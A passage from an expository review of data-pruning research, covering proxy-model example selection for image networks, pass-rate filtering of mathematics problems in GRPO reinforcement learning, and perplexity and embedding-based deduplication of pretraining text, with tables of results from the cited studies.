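In *Selection via Proxy*, Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019) saved more training time by removing more images and using networks that differed more in size. They wanted to train a ResNet-164, which takes about 4 hours on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-20 trains in under half an hour, but its error is 2.5 points higher. They kept the half of the images that the ResNet-20 forgot most often and trained the ResNet-164 on them, with no significant increase in error. The whole process took 2 hours and 20 minutes. The ResNet-20 worked as well for choosing the images as the ResNet-164 itself.

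The method worked less well on their other datasets. On ImageNet, selecting examples with either a ResNet-18 or the target ResNet-50 could not make the dataset much smaller without raising the ResNet-50's error, so the problem there was the score, not the size of the scoring network. On 3.6 million Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative, a simple text classifier that trains in under 10 minutes on an ordinary processor was used to select 20% for removal. The error of a 29-layer network rose by only 0.1 points, and the total time fell from 16 hours 40 minutes to 13 and a half hours. When the task was to predict the number of stars, selecting reviews with either the small or the large model did no better than removing them at random.

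These tests mostly use removal rates at which deletion works anyway. Zheng and colleagues went further and trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 subsets selected using a ResNet-18's forgetting scores. The table compares the ResNet-50's gain over random removal with the ResNet-18's.

| Removal rate | ResNet-50, random removal | ResNet-50, least forgotten first | Gain, ResNet-50 (points) | Gain, ResNet-18 (points) |
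|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.53% | 95.22% | +0.69 | +1.03 |
| 50% | 92.87% | 94.67% | +1.80 | +1.89 |
| 70% | 89.03% | 91.95% | +2.92 | −0.38 |
| 80% | 88.48% | 71.10% | −17.38 | −25.24 |
| 90% | 78.94% | 35.21% | −43.73 | −45.01 |

The ranking carries over from the ResNet-18 to the ResNet-50, and so does the collapse in accuracy. The collapse seems to come slightly later on the ResNet-50, judging by the results at 70% removed, but random removal scored suspiciously low there, barely higher than at 80%. At 90% removed, the selection method with bands and a cut-off gave 85.65% on the ResNet-50 and 85.70% on the ResNet-18. Zheng and colleagues did not test a ranking made by the ResNet-50 itself, so their results don't show whether it would have been better.

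### Similar rankings, different examples

Coleman and colleagues found that networks of different depths ranked examples about as similarly as two runs of the same network did. Depth may not matter, or noise between runs may be large enough to hide its effect. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, and 20 each of wider, deeper, narrower and shallower networks. After they averaged out the noise, many images had significantly different scores in different networks, and only a minority had scores that did not depend on the network. The scores of eight well-chosen images were enough to identify the type of network.

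Even so, a single underlying scale of difficulty accounted for most of the variation between scores, so a ranking from one network is useful for another. The easiest images' scores also varied least from run to run, but they lie close together, so small changes can still reorder them. Kwok and colleagues averaged scores over five runs and split the images into an easy half and a hard half. When they repeated the process, between 5% and 20% of the images moved from one half to the other.

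Which examples count as easy probably depends more on the type of network than on its size. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) scores each image by how deep in a network its prediction settles. These scores were highly consistent between seeds and similar networks. Scores from two convolutional networks, a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, agreed more with each other than with scores from a fully connected network, which has no built-in preference for local patterns.

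Language models of different sizes also respond similarly to changes in training data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different text collections and compared their losses on six test sets. A collection that gave the 760-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for a 57-million-parameter model, which took 175 times less computation to train. This held on some tests even when the small model did no better than guessing. The smallest model took 370 times less computation to train, but its losses were a poor guide to the large model's on two sets of factual and reading questions.

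Khaddaj and colleagues then used the smaller models to select pretraining text for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected text beat random text at every proxy size, and the benefit began to shrink only when the selecting model used four times less computation. So a small model may be able to compare whole collections but be too small to choose individual passages. Their method estimates how much each passage helps on a particular test, not how easy it is.

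### Capacity, prior knowledge and the amount of data

"Model size" mixes three things that usually change together:

- Capacity is how complicated a pattern a model can learn when it has enough data.
- Prior knowledge is what its weights already encode before it trains on the dataset in question.
- The number of examples per parameter falls as the model grows, if the dataset stays the same.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the same 1.5B mathematics model on subsets of different sizes drawn from 94,000 worked solutions, using the length of a solution as its difficulty score. On small subsets, removing the longest 10% of solutions improved accuracy, while removing the shortest 10% gave little benefit. On large subsets, removing the longest 10% reduced accuracy and removing the shortest 10% improved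 it. The best difficulty to train on also rose with the amount of data, as in the perceptron theory, where the number of examples per parameter determines whether to keep the easiest or the hardest examples.

Liu and colleagues also changed prior knowledge while keeping model size fixed. They generated arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 20 operations to solve. They gave one copy of the 1.5B model preliminary training on problems with 2 to 6 operations and another copy on problems with 2 to 8, then fine-tuned both on new sets. The best fine-tuning problems for the second copy were harder than those for the first. Both copies have the same number of weights, so capacity can't explain the difference. Fine-tuning on problems that were too easy improved accuracy on short problems but reduced it on long ones. Fine-tuning on too few problems that were too hard reduced accuracy at every length,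 although the training loss had converged.

Pretraining can teach a model what it would have learned from the deleted examples. Sorscher and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned it on a tenth of CIFAR-10, chosen by the EL2N score, without losing accuracy. Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a tenth chosen by the same score, and its accuracy collapsed. The architectures also differ, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Sorscher and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 networks pretrained on as little as half of ImageNet did as well on CIFAR-10 as those pretrained on all of ImageNet, after fine-tuning on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

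Pretrained models can still need some easy examples. A pretrained Chinese BERT lost 7 points on OCNLI when Chen and Zhou removed the easiest 30%, and RoBERTa failed to learn WinoGrande from a small set without easy examples.

Capacity is the hardest of the three to isolate. Gao and colleagues use it to explain why the easy share rose from 63.7% to 81.3% between the 3B and 14B models. The number of pairs per parameter can't be the reason. The 14B model has the fewest, and in the perceptron theory having fewer pairs per parameter favours keeping only easy examples. But the larger Qwen models probably also learned more during pretraining, which could produce the same shift. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) likewise attributes the harm from very hard mathematics problems to a capacity limit below 3 billion parameters. But in its reinforcement learning experiments, the 3B model also did better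 on the second-hardest level when it trained only on the three easier levels.

Image networks trained from scratch have no prior knowledge, so they better isolate the effect of capacity. Largely the same images were unnecessary for a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, and the accuracy of both collapsed when 70% to 80% of the images were removed, or slightly earlier. But these networks differ by only a few points in accuracy, far less than a 3B language model differs from a 14B one. A comparable test on language models would need models of different sizes with equal knowledge, which is hard to arrange because larger models usually learn more from the same text.

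## Reinforcement learning on mathematics: dropping problems the model already solves

Developers can train a language model on its own attempts at mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answers. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and unlike preference tuning, it doesn't need pairs of answers that someone has already ranked. Each training example is a problem with its correct final answer, and the usual difficulty score is the pass rate, the share of the model's attempts that are correct. A problem that the model solves on every attempt doesn't change the model's weights, so there seems to be no reason to keep it. An image network, by contrast, still changes its weights slightly for an easy photograph, because the probability it gives to the correct class never quite reaches 1. A problem that the language model solves nearly every time can still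 change its weights, because some attempts fail.

### How a group of answers becomes an update

Most of the recipes below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers to one problem from the current model, usually 8 or 16, with some randomness.
2. Give each answer a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group average.
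4. Adjust the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If seven of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. The update mostly makes that one wrong answer less probable. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

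*Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, adds that uniform groups dilute the update for the whole batch, making it smaller and more sensitive to noise. Mistral therefore leaves these groups out of its batches. But by then the model has already written the answers, which takes most of the computation according to *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), a guide to training a 12.7-billion-parameter model. Dropping a problem that always produces uniform groups avoids this computation, and no learning is lost as long as the model keeps solving the problem.

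The zero-update argument has two exceptions. First, developers often add other terms to the reward, so eight correct answers can earn different rewards. Mistral, for example, gives a bonus for reasoning in the user's language and a penalty for answers close to the length limit. Second, some versions of GRPO penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) points out that this penalty dominates the update when all the answers in a group earn the same reward.

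### How often an easy problem still gives an update

If the model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, a group of eight contains both correct and wrong answers with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Pass rate | Chance that a group of 8 gives an update | Answers sampled per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 14 |
| 15/16 | 0.40 | 20 |
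| 0.99 | 0.08 | 104 |

A problem that the model solves nine times out of ten still gives an update in more than half of its groups. At a pass rate of 0.99, it takes about 13 groups, or 104 answers, to get one that gives an update. The argument for dropping such a problem is that it takes too much sampling for what the model learns from it. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 gives updates as often as one with a pass rate of 0.9.

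Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, checked the formula against real training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 1,023 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using five seeds. An earlier study had sorted 901 of these problems into easy, learnable and "unlearnable". Easy problems produced mixed groups in 79% of their appearances, learnable ones in 47% and "unlearnable" ones in 32%. The shares that the formula predicted from pass rates measured before training had a correlation of 0.82 with the observed shares.

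The easy problems therefore supplied the most updates, an average of 5.3 per problem in each run, compared with 3.1 for the learnable problems and 2.1 for the "unlearnable" ones. But they were easy only relative to the others. In a sample that Chakma and colleagues examined closely, the untrained model solved a typical easy problem in 65 of 200 attempts, and many other studies would count such a problem as medium or hard.

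A model may also learn different things from easy problems than from harder ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* splits a model's internal activations into separate features and tracks them during training. Easy problems mainly strengthened features linked to direct answers and basic calculation, and weakened those linked to deliberate reasoning. Medium problems strengthened features linked to both calculation and multi-step reasoning.

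### The filters that developers use

Mistral filtered a set of 501,000 problems with checkable answers. Mistral Large 2, an older model, attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral removed the problems the model never solved or solved too often. Mistral then trained a model with 24 billion parameters on the remaining problems, and used this model only to reassess the difficulty of the whole original set, with 16 new attempts per problem. Removing the easiest problems and those still unsolved left 38,000, less than 8% of the original set.

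The second stage was necessary because a weak model fails both on hard problems and on problems that nobody could get right, such as those with a wrong listed answer. After only one pass with Mistral Large 2, Mistral would probably have thrown away many good hard problems as unsolvable. The stronger grader also helped to find wrong answer keys, since Mistral dropped a problem if most of the grader's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the listed one. However, more examples are easy for larger models, so using a strong grader to remove easy problems may also remove some that the model in training still gets wrong.

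Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used a weak and a strong model together to build GURU, a collection of problems in mathematics, code and four other areas. Each model attempted every problem 16 times. They dropped a problem if any of these conditions held:

- The weak model solved it at least 15 times, so it was too easy.
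- The strong model never solved it, so it was probably faulty.
- The weak model solved it more often than the strong one, which they often traced to a wrong answer key that the weak model had memorised.

For mathematics, they also dropped problems that the strong model solved at least 75% of the time if the weak model had at most six fewer successes. For example, they would drop a problem that the strong model solved in 14 of 16 attempts, even if the weak model solved it in only 8. These rules cut the mathematics set from about 118,000 problems to 54,000.

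Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report from NVIDIA, used a lower threshold and removed every problem that an earlier 7B model solved in at least 75% of 16 attempts. This reduced their set from 49,000 problems to 14,000 (18,000 according to another passage). Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MiroMind-M1*, made five attempts at each problem with a 32B model and removed only the problems with five successes or none. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* describes the same rule, but the five attempts come from the model that is about to be trained. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used the model to be trained, and kept the problems that it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts.

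The last column of the table gives the binomial probability that each rule for easy problems removes a problem that the scoring model solves 90% of the time.

| Recipe | Attempts | Dropped as too easy | Chance of dropping a problem with pass rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 16 | at least 15 correct | 51% |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | at least 12 correct | 98% |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | all 5 correct | 59% |
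| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* | 5 | all 5 correct | 59% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 16 | all 16 correct | 19% |

A perfect record is a much weaker test after five attempts than after sixteen.

Li and colleagues argue for keeping fairly easy problems, and found it useful to include those with a pass rate of 0.8. They say these problems reinforce what the model already knows and help keep it near its starting point when training has no penalty for moving away. They suggest that training only on hard problems may draw the model away from reasoning that was already correct, but give no figures for this. The formula gives a simpler reason to keep these problems, since at a pass rate of 0.8 a group of eight attempts produces an update 83% of the time.

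Filtering also takes computation. Wang and colleagues scored 49,000 problems using 16 answers each, or 784,000 answers in total. Their training on mathematics ran for three stages of 100 to 200 steps, with 128 problems per step and 8 answers per problem, for a total of 307,000 to 614,000 answers. If the scoring answers were about as long as the training answers, scoring took more computation than one training run. Filtering could still be worthwhile because Wang and colleagues trained several models on the same set.

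### Bringing solved problems back

A problem's score from before training goes out of date as the model improves, so Wang and colleagues filtered the problems again after each pass through the data. They computed the new scores from the answers the model had just written for training, which required no extra sampling. They removed problems that the model had solved on every attempt or on none.

Wang and colleagues returned a removed problem to the dataset with a probability of 10% if it was too hard and 1% if it was too easy, because the model may since have learned to solve a hard problem or forgotten how to solve an easy one. Toneva and colleagues saw similar forgetting in image networks, which sometimes forgot images they had already learned. Wang and colleagues report that about 90% of their training examples then gave a useful update, and that accuracy was much more stable late in training,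 when the model solved more of the problems every time.

If the model's chance of answering a problem correctly stays at 0.9, and it gives eight answers per problem, the problem has a 57% chance of staying in the training set after each pass. If removed problems return only through the 1% draw, about 19% of such problems remain after three passes. Wang and colleagues do not compare different return rates, so it is unclear whether 1% is enough to prevent forgetting, or whether the model would have forgotten much without it.

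### Runs with and without the easy problems

None of the reports on Magistral, Nemotron-Cascade, MiroMind-M1 and Motif compares training with and without the easy problems while keeping everything else equal, so their models' good results are weak evidence that the filters help. Rahman and colleagues also trained only on filtered problems.

Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the full mathematics set and another on the filtered set, each for 200 steps, and tested both on mathematics, programming and questions about tables.

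| Test | Trained on all problems | Trained on filtered problems |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| AMC (mathematics, competition) | 52.1% | 58.4% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, harder competition) | 15.8% | 21.7% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.3% | 73.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programs) | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5% | 53.5% |
| MultiHiertt (harder tables) | 32.0% | 35.5% |

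Filtering helped on every mathematics test, especially the competitions, and hurt on the easier tests in other areas. Accuracy on HumanEval fell sharply after about 100 steps on the filtered set, and accuracy on HiTab after about 150. Cheng and colleagues recommend strict filtering only when the sole aim is to solve hard problems in the same area. But their filter also removes unsolvable and probably mislabelled problems, so the gains in mathematics can't be credited to the removal of easy ones. The same limitation applies to *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), which reports a gain for an 8B model from removing problems with pass rates of 0 and 1 together.

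Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the easy problems, and both favour keeping some of them. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) describes a method that first samples some answers to each problem, then explores further from them. Skipping the problems whose first answers were all correct lowered the accuracy of a 1.5B model, because a later answer to such a problem could still be wrong. The drop was small, since average accuracy over six mathematics tests differed by at most 0.8 points among the versions with adaptive sampling.

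*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* excluded problems on which the model's attempts were all correct or all wrong, then sorted the rest into easy, medium and hard by the results of eight attempts. Models of 1.5B and 7B parameters were trained on each level. Medium problems helped most, easy ones gave smaller but stable gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together did better than training on any single level or on the full set, so it was better to drop the hard problems and keep the easy ones that the model still sometimes got wrong.

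Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They scored the difficulty of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, the set of school-level problems, using five attempts at each. They then trained models for the same number of steps on the easiest 10%, the middle 10%, the hardest 10% or a random 10%. The table shows the gain in test accuracy over the untrained model, in percentage points.

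| Problems kept | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 (14B) | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10% | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 36.5 |
| Middle 10% | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 39.4 |
| Random 10% | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| Hardest 10% | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest tenth of problems worked best for all four models, but its advantage over a random tenth ranged from under 1 point to about 5. The gaps between the easiest tenth and everything else were much larger, and the number of mixed groups explains most of this. For Qwen3-4B, only 3.7% of training steps on the easiest problems had a mixed group, against 34.1% on the hardest. The easiest problems may have done badly because they led to so few updates, rather than because each update taught less. For Llama-3.1-8B, which started out much weaker on GSM8K, the easiest problems gave mixed groups in 20.9% of steps, and training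 on them worked almost as well as training on the hardest.

Pikus and colleagues also compared training on the full set with training on only the problems that the untrained model solved less than 25% of the time. On GSM8K, dropping the other problems raised test accuracy from 77% to 84% for Qwen3-4B, from 85% to 92% for Phi-4 and from 85% to 86% for Qwen3-8B. This is the best evidence that removal can help, although the 25% threshold removes medium problems as well as easy ones. On a second task, keeping track of objects that change places, removal helped Qwen3-4B but lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 84% to 81%. That test has about 125 questions, so the three-point drop could be due to chance.

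The evidence that training on hard problems also prepares a model for harder tests is weaker. Qwen3-4B solved 5 of the 15 questions in an AIME competition (33.3%) before training and 6 (40%) after training on the hardest tenth of the training problems.

*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) compares training on easy problems, hard problems and a uniform mix of difficulties. One set of 1,000 problems had a pass rate of 7/8 and another had a pass rate of 1/8, so in both sets a group of eight attempts had a 66% chance of being mixed, with both right and wrong answers. The model trained on easy problems reached its peak accuracy on AIME 2024 first, but its peak was the lowest. The model trained on hard problems took longest and had the highest peak, and the uniform mix fell in between. As the model improves, the easy problems soon stop giving updates, while the hard ones move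 into the range where nearly every group is mixed. AIME problems are also hard, so this test favours training on hard ones.

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, cite the result from Pikus and colleagues as one reason for training only on the 5,399 hardest of about 103,000 problems. They did not compare this with training on the whole set. They selected the problems by a fixed difficulty rating and used the same ones for three 8B models. After training, Qwen3 solved about 80% of the test problems, while Llama 3.1 and Apertus solved less than 4%. Kazakov and Javat suggest that the amount of pretraining explains the gap. Problems that Llama 3.1 and Apertus almost never solved would also have given them almost no groups of attempts with both right and wrong answers to learn from.

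### Unstable labels and small differences in accuracy

Chakma and colleagues tested how reliable difficulty labels are when they come from a few attempts. They labelled a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time, repeated the scoring, and measured agreement as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The predicted agreement was only 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 took about 40 attempts, and 0.90 would take about 242. These figures depend on how many problems lie close to the threshold, so they don't apply directly to a filter for easy problems. Such a filter has the same underlying problem, though, because 5 or 16 attempts can't reliably distinguish a pass rate of 0.9 from one of 0.99.

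Most of the instability came from sampling. With 32 attempts per problem, two scorings of the same model agreed at 0.80, and scorings of models from different training runs agreed at 0.75. Combining the labels from several runs could increase the instability. Two reasonable rules for combining five runs selected 74 and 228 problems from the same 292 candidates. Chakma and colleagues found it better to pool all the attempts into one estimate. With 128 attempts per problem, pooling gave an agreement of 0.88, compared with 0.79 when they split the attempts into four blocks and required all four to agree.

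They then tested whether unstable labels damage training. They trained the 0.5B model on the full set and on four reduced sets, with five seeds and 120 update steps each. One reduced set left out the 218 problems that all five runs had flagged, and another left out the 404 that at least one run had flagged. For the other two, they removed the same numbers of problems at random. They also used the formula for mixed groups to estimate the share of useful updates that each deletion would remove from a pass through the data.

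| Problems removed | Useful updates removed | Accuracy on 500 held-out problems | Accuracy on 2,000 other held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 31.40% | 45.06% |
| 218 flagged by all runs | 5% | 31.20% | 44.99% |
| 218 at random | 22% | 31.21% | 44.74% |
| 404 flagged by at least one run | 28% | 30.95% | 44.98% |
| 404 at random | 40% | 30.83% | 44.48% |

All the accuracy gaps are below 0.6 points. Only the random removal of 404 problems caused a loss unlikely to be due to chance, and it was just under 0.6 points on both tests. Chakma and colleagues caution that their experiment could not reliably detect differences of less than about half a point, so it doesn't prove that the sets are equally good. The fixed number of steps also reduces the effect of deletion. The training program keeps drawing problems until it has 32 mixed groups for a step, so after a deletion the model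 trains on the remaining problems more often.

The experiment is better evidence about filtering in general than about removing easy problems, because the filter targeted hard ones. Models trained on the full set never solved 83% of the 218 problems in 160 attempts each, so removing them could hardly lower performance. Another passage in the paper describes 218 problems that earned no reward during training, 116 of which the model later solved at least once in 128 attempts. If these are the same problems, the two figures are hard to reconcile. Only the random removals took out many easy problems, and performance fell only slightly even though 40% of the useful updates were gone.

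Rahman and colleagues cut the training set much further, to 8 problems drawn at random across the levels of difficulty and repeated to fill every batch. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, kept improving for 302 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH500. At that step, it was 1.1 points ahead of a run with 2,048 problems, averaged over two mathematics tests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, without this specialised pretraining, nearly reached its highest training reward after 55 steps and had gained only 10.8 points. Once a model solves all 8 problems on almost every attempt, they give almost no further updates. Llama needed at least 512 problems to improve substantially on new ones.

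## Pretraining text: removing passages a model already predicts well

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, so the text needs no separate labels or answers. A passage can seem dispensable because it is easy, meaning a model already predicts its tokens well, or because it is redundant, meaning it nearly repeats other text in the collection. Researchers have tried deleting both kinds.

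### Perplexity as a difficulty score

The usual score for predictable text is perplexity. For a passage of n tokens, where p is the probability that the model gives to each actual next token, it is

perplexity = e^( −(1/n) · Σ log p )

Suppose an easy passage has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.16, its fourth root is about 0.63, and the perplexity is 1/0.63, or about 1.6. A hard passage might have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.001 and 0.05, which give a perplexity of 100, the same as if each token had been one of 100 equally likely options.

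The same formula measures the finished model on held-out text, where lower is better. A 1% lower perplexity means the held-out loss is about 0.01 lower.

### The lowest, middle and highest part of the ranking

In *When Less is More*, Marion and colleagues started from 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after filtering out repetitive and toxic pages. They cut the text into passages of 2,048 tokens and scored each passage by perplexity, by EL2N averaged over its tokens, and by memorisation. Their memorisation score, which differs from the one used for images, is the share of 32 tokens that a model reproduces exactly after reading the 32 before them.

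For each type of score, the researchers kept the 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of passages with the lowest, middle or highest scores, and trained a new model with 124 million parameters on them for a fixed number of updates. Keeping the middle 50% means deleting a quarter of the passages at each end. The test set came from the same crawl and went through the same filters.

| Score | Part kept | Test perplexity against the full dataset |
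|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Middle 50% | 0.97% lower |
| Perplexity | Middle 30% | 0.80% lower |
| EL2N | Middle 50% (its best result) | No improvement |
| Memorisation | Least memorised 70% (its best result) | No improvement |

Keeping the passages with mid-range perplexity worked best. Keeping the highest-perplexity passages, which amounts to deleting only easy text, was less reliable, and keeping the lowest-perplexity passages, which are the easiest, was worst. Selection by perplexity beat random removal at every rate, while selection by EL2N or memorisation did about as well as random removal.

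The lowest- and highest-perplexity passages both include text that teaches a model little. The paper's samples include website licence terms that recur almost word for word, which a model can predict without learning anything new. They also include garbled advertising for online betting, which is hard to predict because it makes little sense. Unusual but valuable writing can also have high perplexity.

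When a 52-billion-parameter model scored the passages, the model trained on the selected text had a perplexity 2.2% better than the best result with a 124-million-parameter scorer. With the larger scorers, keeping the middle 30% or 50% also beat keeping the middle 70%. This fits the perceptron theory, in which more data can be removed when the scoring model is more accurate.

Marion and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the best selection lowered its test perplexity by 1.5%. But random removal also beat the full dataset in some of these runs, so part of a gain this small may be due to chance. They describe this training as a single pass over the data, although the number of updates and the batch size they report imply two.

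*Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024) describes a test on about 3 billion tokens of C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl. After training on all of the text, a model with 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 90.23 on a separate news collection. With 40% of the text removed, perplexity was 84.19 when passages were chosen by perplexity and 93.73 when they were chosen at random. Random removal gave a higher perplexity at 30% removed (99.89) than at 40%, so chance accounts for some of the differences here too.

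### Near-duplicates

Simple deduplication compares strings of words and misses passages that express the same thing in different words. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, compared meanings instead:

1. Run each document through a pretrained model and record its embedding, the list of numbers that the model produces for it.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters with k-means.
3. Within each cluster, compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
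4. Treat pairs above a chosen similarity as duplicates, keep one document from each group, and delete the rest.

Clustering makes finding duplicates feasible because only documents in the same cluster need to be compared. In C4, many of the duplicates were templates in which only a name or a place changed, and one cluster consisted mostly of Nike shoe advertisements.

Abbas and colleagues tested the method on C4 with small language models. It beat random removal, and with 80% of the text left it matched an older word-matching method that kept 96%. One pass over the reduced text gave a higher perplexity than one pass over all of it. When they continued training on the reduced text, the model matched the full run with 5% less computation when 20% of the text was removed, and with 10% to 15% less at higher removal rates. On a collection of 440 million captioned images, which contained far more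 duplicates, they could remove 37% without loss and half with a loss of under 0.5 points.

In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) added a second stage after removing duplicates. They clustered the remaining documents again and deleted those closest to the cluster centres, ranking them by the same distance score that Sorscher and colleagues had used on ImageNet. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens in three ways, with three seeds each. The table gives perplexity on two kinds of held-out text.

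| Training text | Passes | Text from outside web crawls | Instructions with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion random tokens | 1 | 16.27 | 14.19 |
| 20 billion random tokens | 2 | 16.39 | 14.37 |
| 20 billion tokens chosen by D4 | 2 | 16.10 | 13.85 |

Repeating randomly chosen text gave slightly worse results than training on new text, but repeating selected text gave better results than either. In a larger test, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens selected from a pool of 400 billion. It reached the baseline's perplexity with about 20% fewer updates, which saved 4,300 GPU hours. Computing the embeddings took 888 of those hours.

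However, text with many duplicates can be useful. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens drawn from DCLM-baseline, a strictly filtered web collection. Drawing documents uniformly gave an average score of 44.4 on 22 tasks, compared with 41.7 when duplicates were removed from the whole collection before drawing. Uniform drawing favours documents that exist in many copies, and these tend to be better. Keeping one copy of each document that had at least seven duplicates gave 45.8, although this discards over 96% of the documents. Training on the copies was harmful, and a sample that preserved them scored 34.1.

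More recent web pipelines still use embeddings to remove duplicates, but are more cautious about what counts as a duplicate. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes clusters in which up to 99.96% of the documents are duplicates. To avoid deleting useful technical documents, it replaces the usual fixed threshold with a weighted vote for pairs whose similarity is between 0.90 and 1.00.

What counts as a duplicate also depends on the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the weight changes that a document and its translation call for. In weak models these had little in common, while in stronger models they pointed in increasingly similar directions. Kazdan and colleagues express the consequence as an effective number of documents:

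effective number = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Suppose a model reads 10 million documents with 1 million distinct meanings, and let ρ be the share of a document's weight change that comes from its meaning rather than its wording. The effective number of documents is 5 million at ρ = 0.1 and 1.7 million at ρ = 0.5. A stronger model has a higher ρ, so the same text is more redundant for it. In training runs, a limited pool of documents hardly affected the smallest models but raised the held-out loss of larger ones. These runs used exact copies and models of at most 344 million parameters, so the effect of paraphrases on much larger models is an extrapolation.

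### Held-out loss and accuracy on tasks

Developers mostly want a model that performs tasks well, and a lower loss on held-out web text doesn't guarantee this. Marion and colleagues fine-tuned their models on six language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Average accuracy was 64.3% for the model pretrained on the full dataset and 64.4% for the one pretrained on the middle 50% by perplexity, even though the second model had better test perplexity. The middle 30% by EL2N gave 65.9%, although selection by EL2N never beat the full dataset on test perplexity. These averages are weak evidence for any method, because on two of the tasks, each with two possible answers, the models were right about half the time, which is about what guessing would give.

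With text selected by D4, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 16 tasks was 2% higher than with random text. But in the tests on 1.3-billion-parameter models, selection always worsened perplexity on held-out web pages. Tirumala and colleagues found that perplexity worsened most on pages that were close to training documents and that the model had predicted well before selection. Deletion had left fewer training documents near those pages, the same loss of coverage that hurt the image networks on CIFAR-10.

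They argue that web test pages are too similar to the training text to measure generalisation well, and across their runs, models with higher task accuracy had slightly worse perplexity on web pages. This is a good reason to prefer task accuracy when the aim is a model that answers questions. Deleting the most typical web pages would still worsen predictions of ordinary web text.

### Repetition and the computing budget

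When the number of training tokens is fixed, deleting text means repeating the rest more often. Marion and colleagues, for example, trained their 124-million-parameter models on about 33.6 billion tokens each, using a dataset that had 7.6 billion tokens before deletion.

| Share kept | Tokens kept (billions) | Passes with a budget of 7.6 billion | Passes with a budget of 33.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
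| 100% | 7.6 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 2 | 8.8 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 10 | 44 |

A passage teaches less each time the model reads it. A larger budget increases the number of repeats, so at some point new text of lower quality becomes more useful than another pass over the best text. Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, developed this argument for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They describe a model's error after n examples as a·n^b + d, where b is negative and a steeper b means more useful data. They assume that b shrinks with repetition:

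b on the (k + 1)th reading = b · (1/2)^(k/τ)

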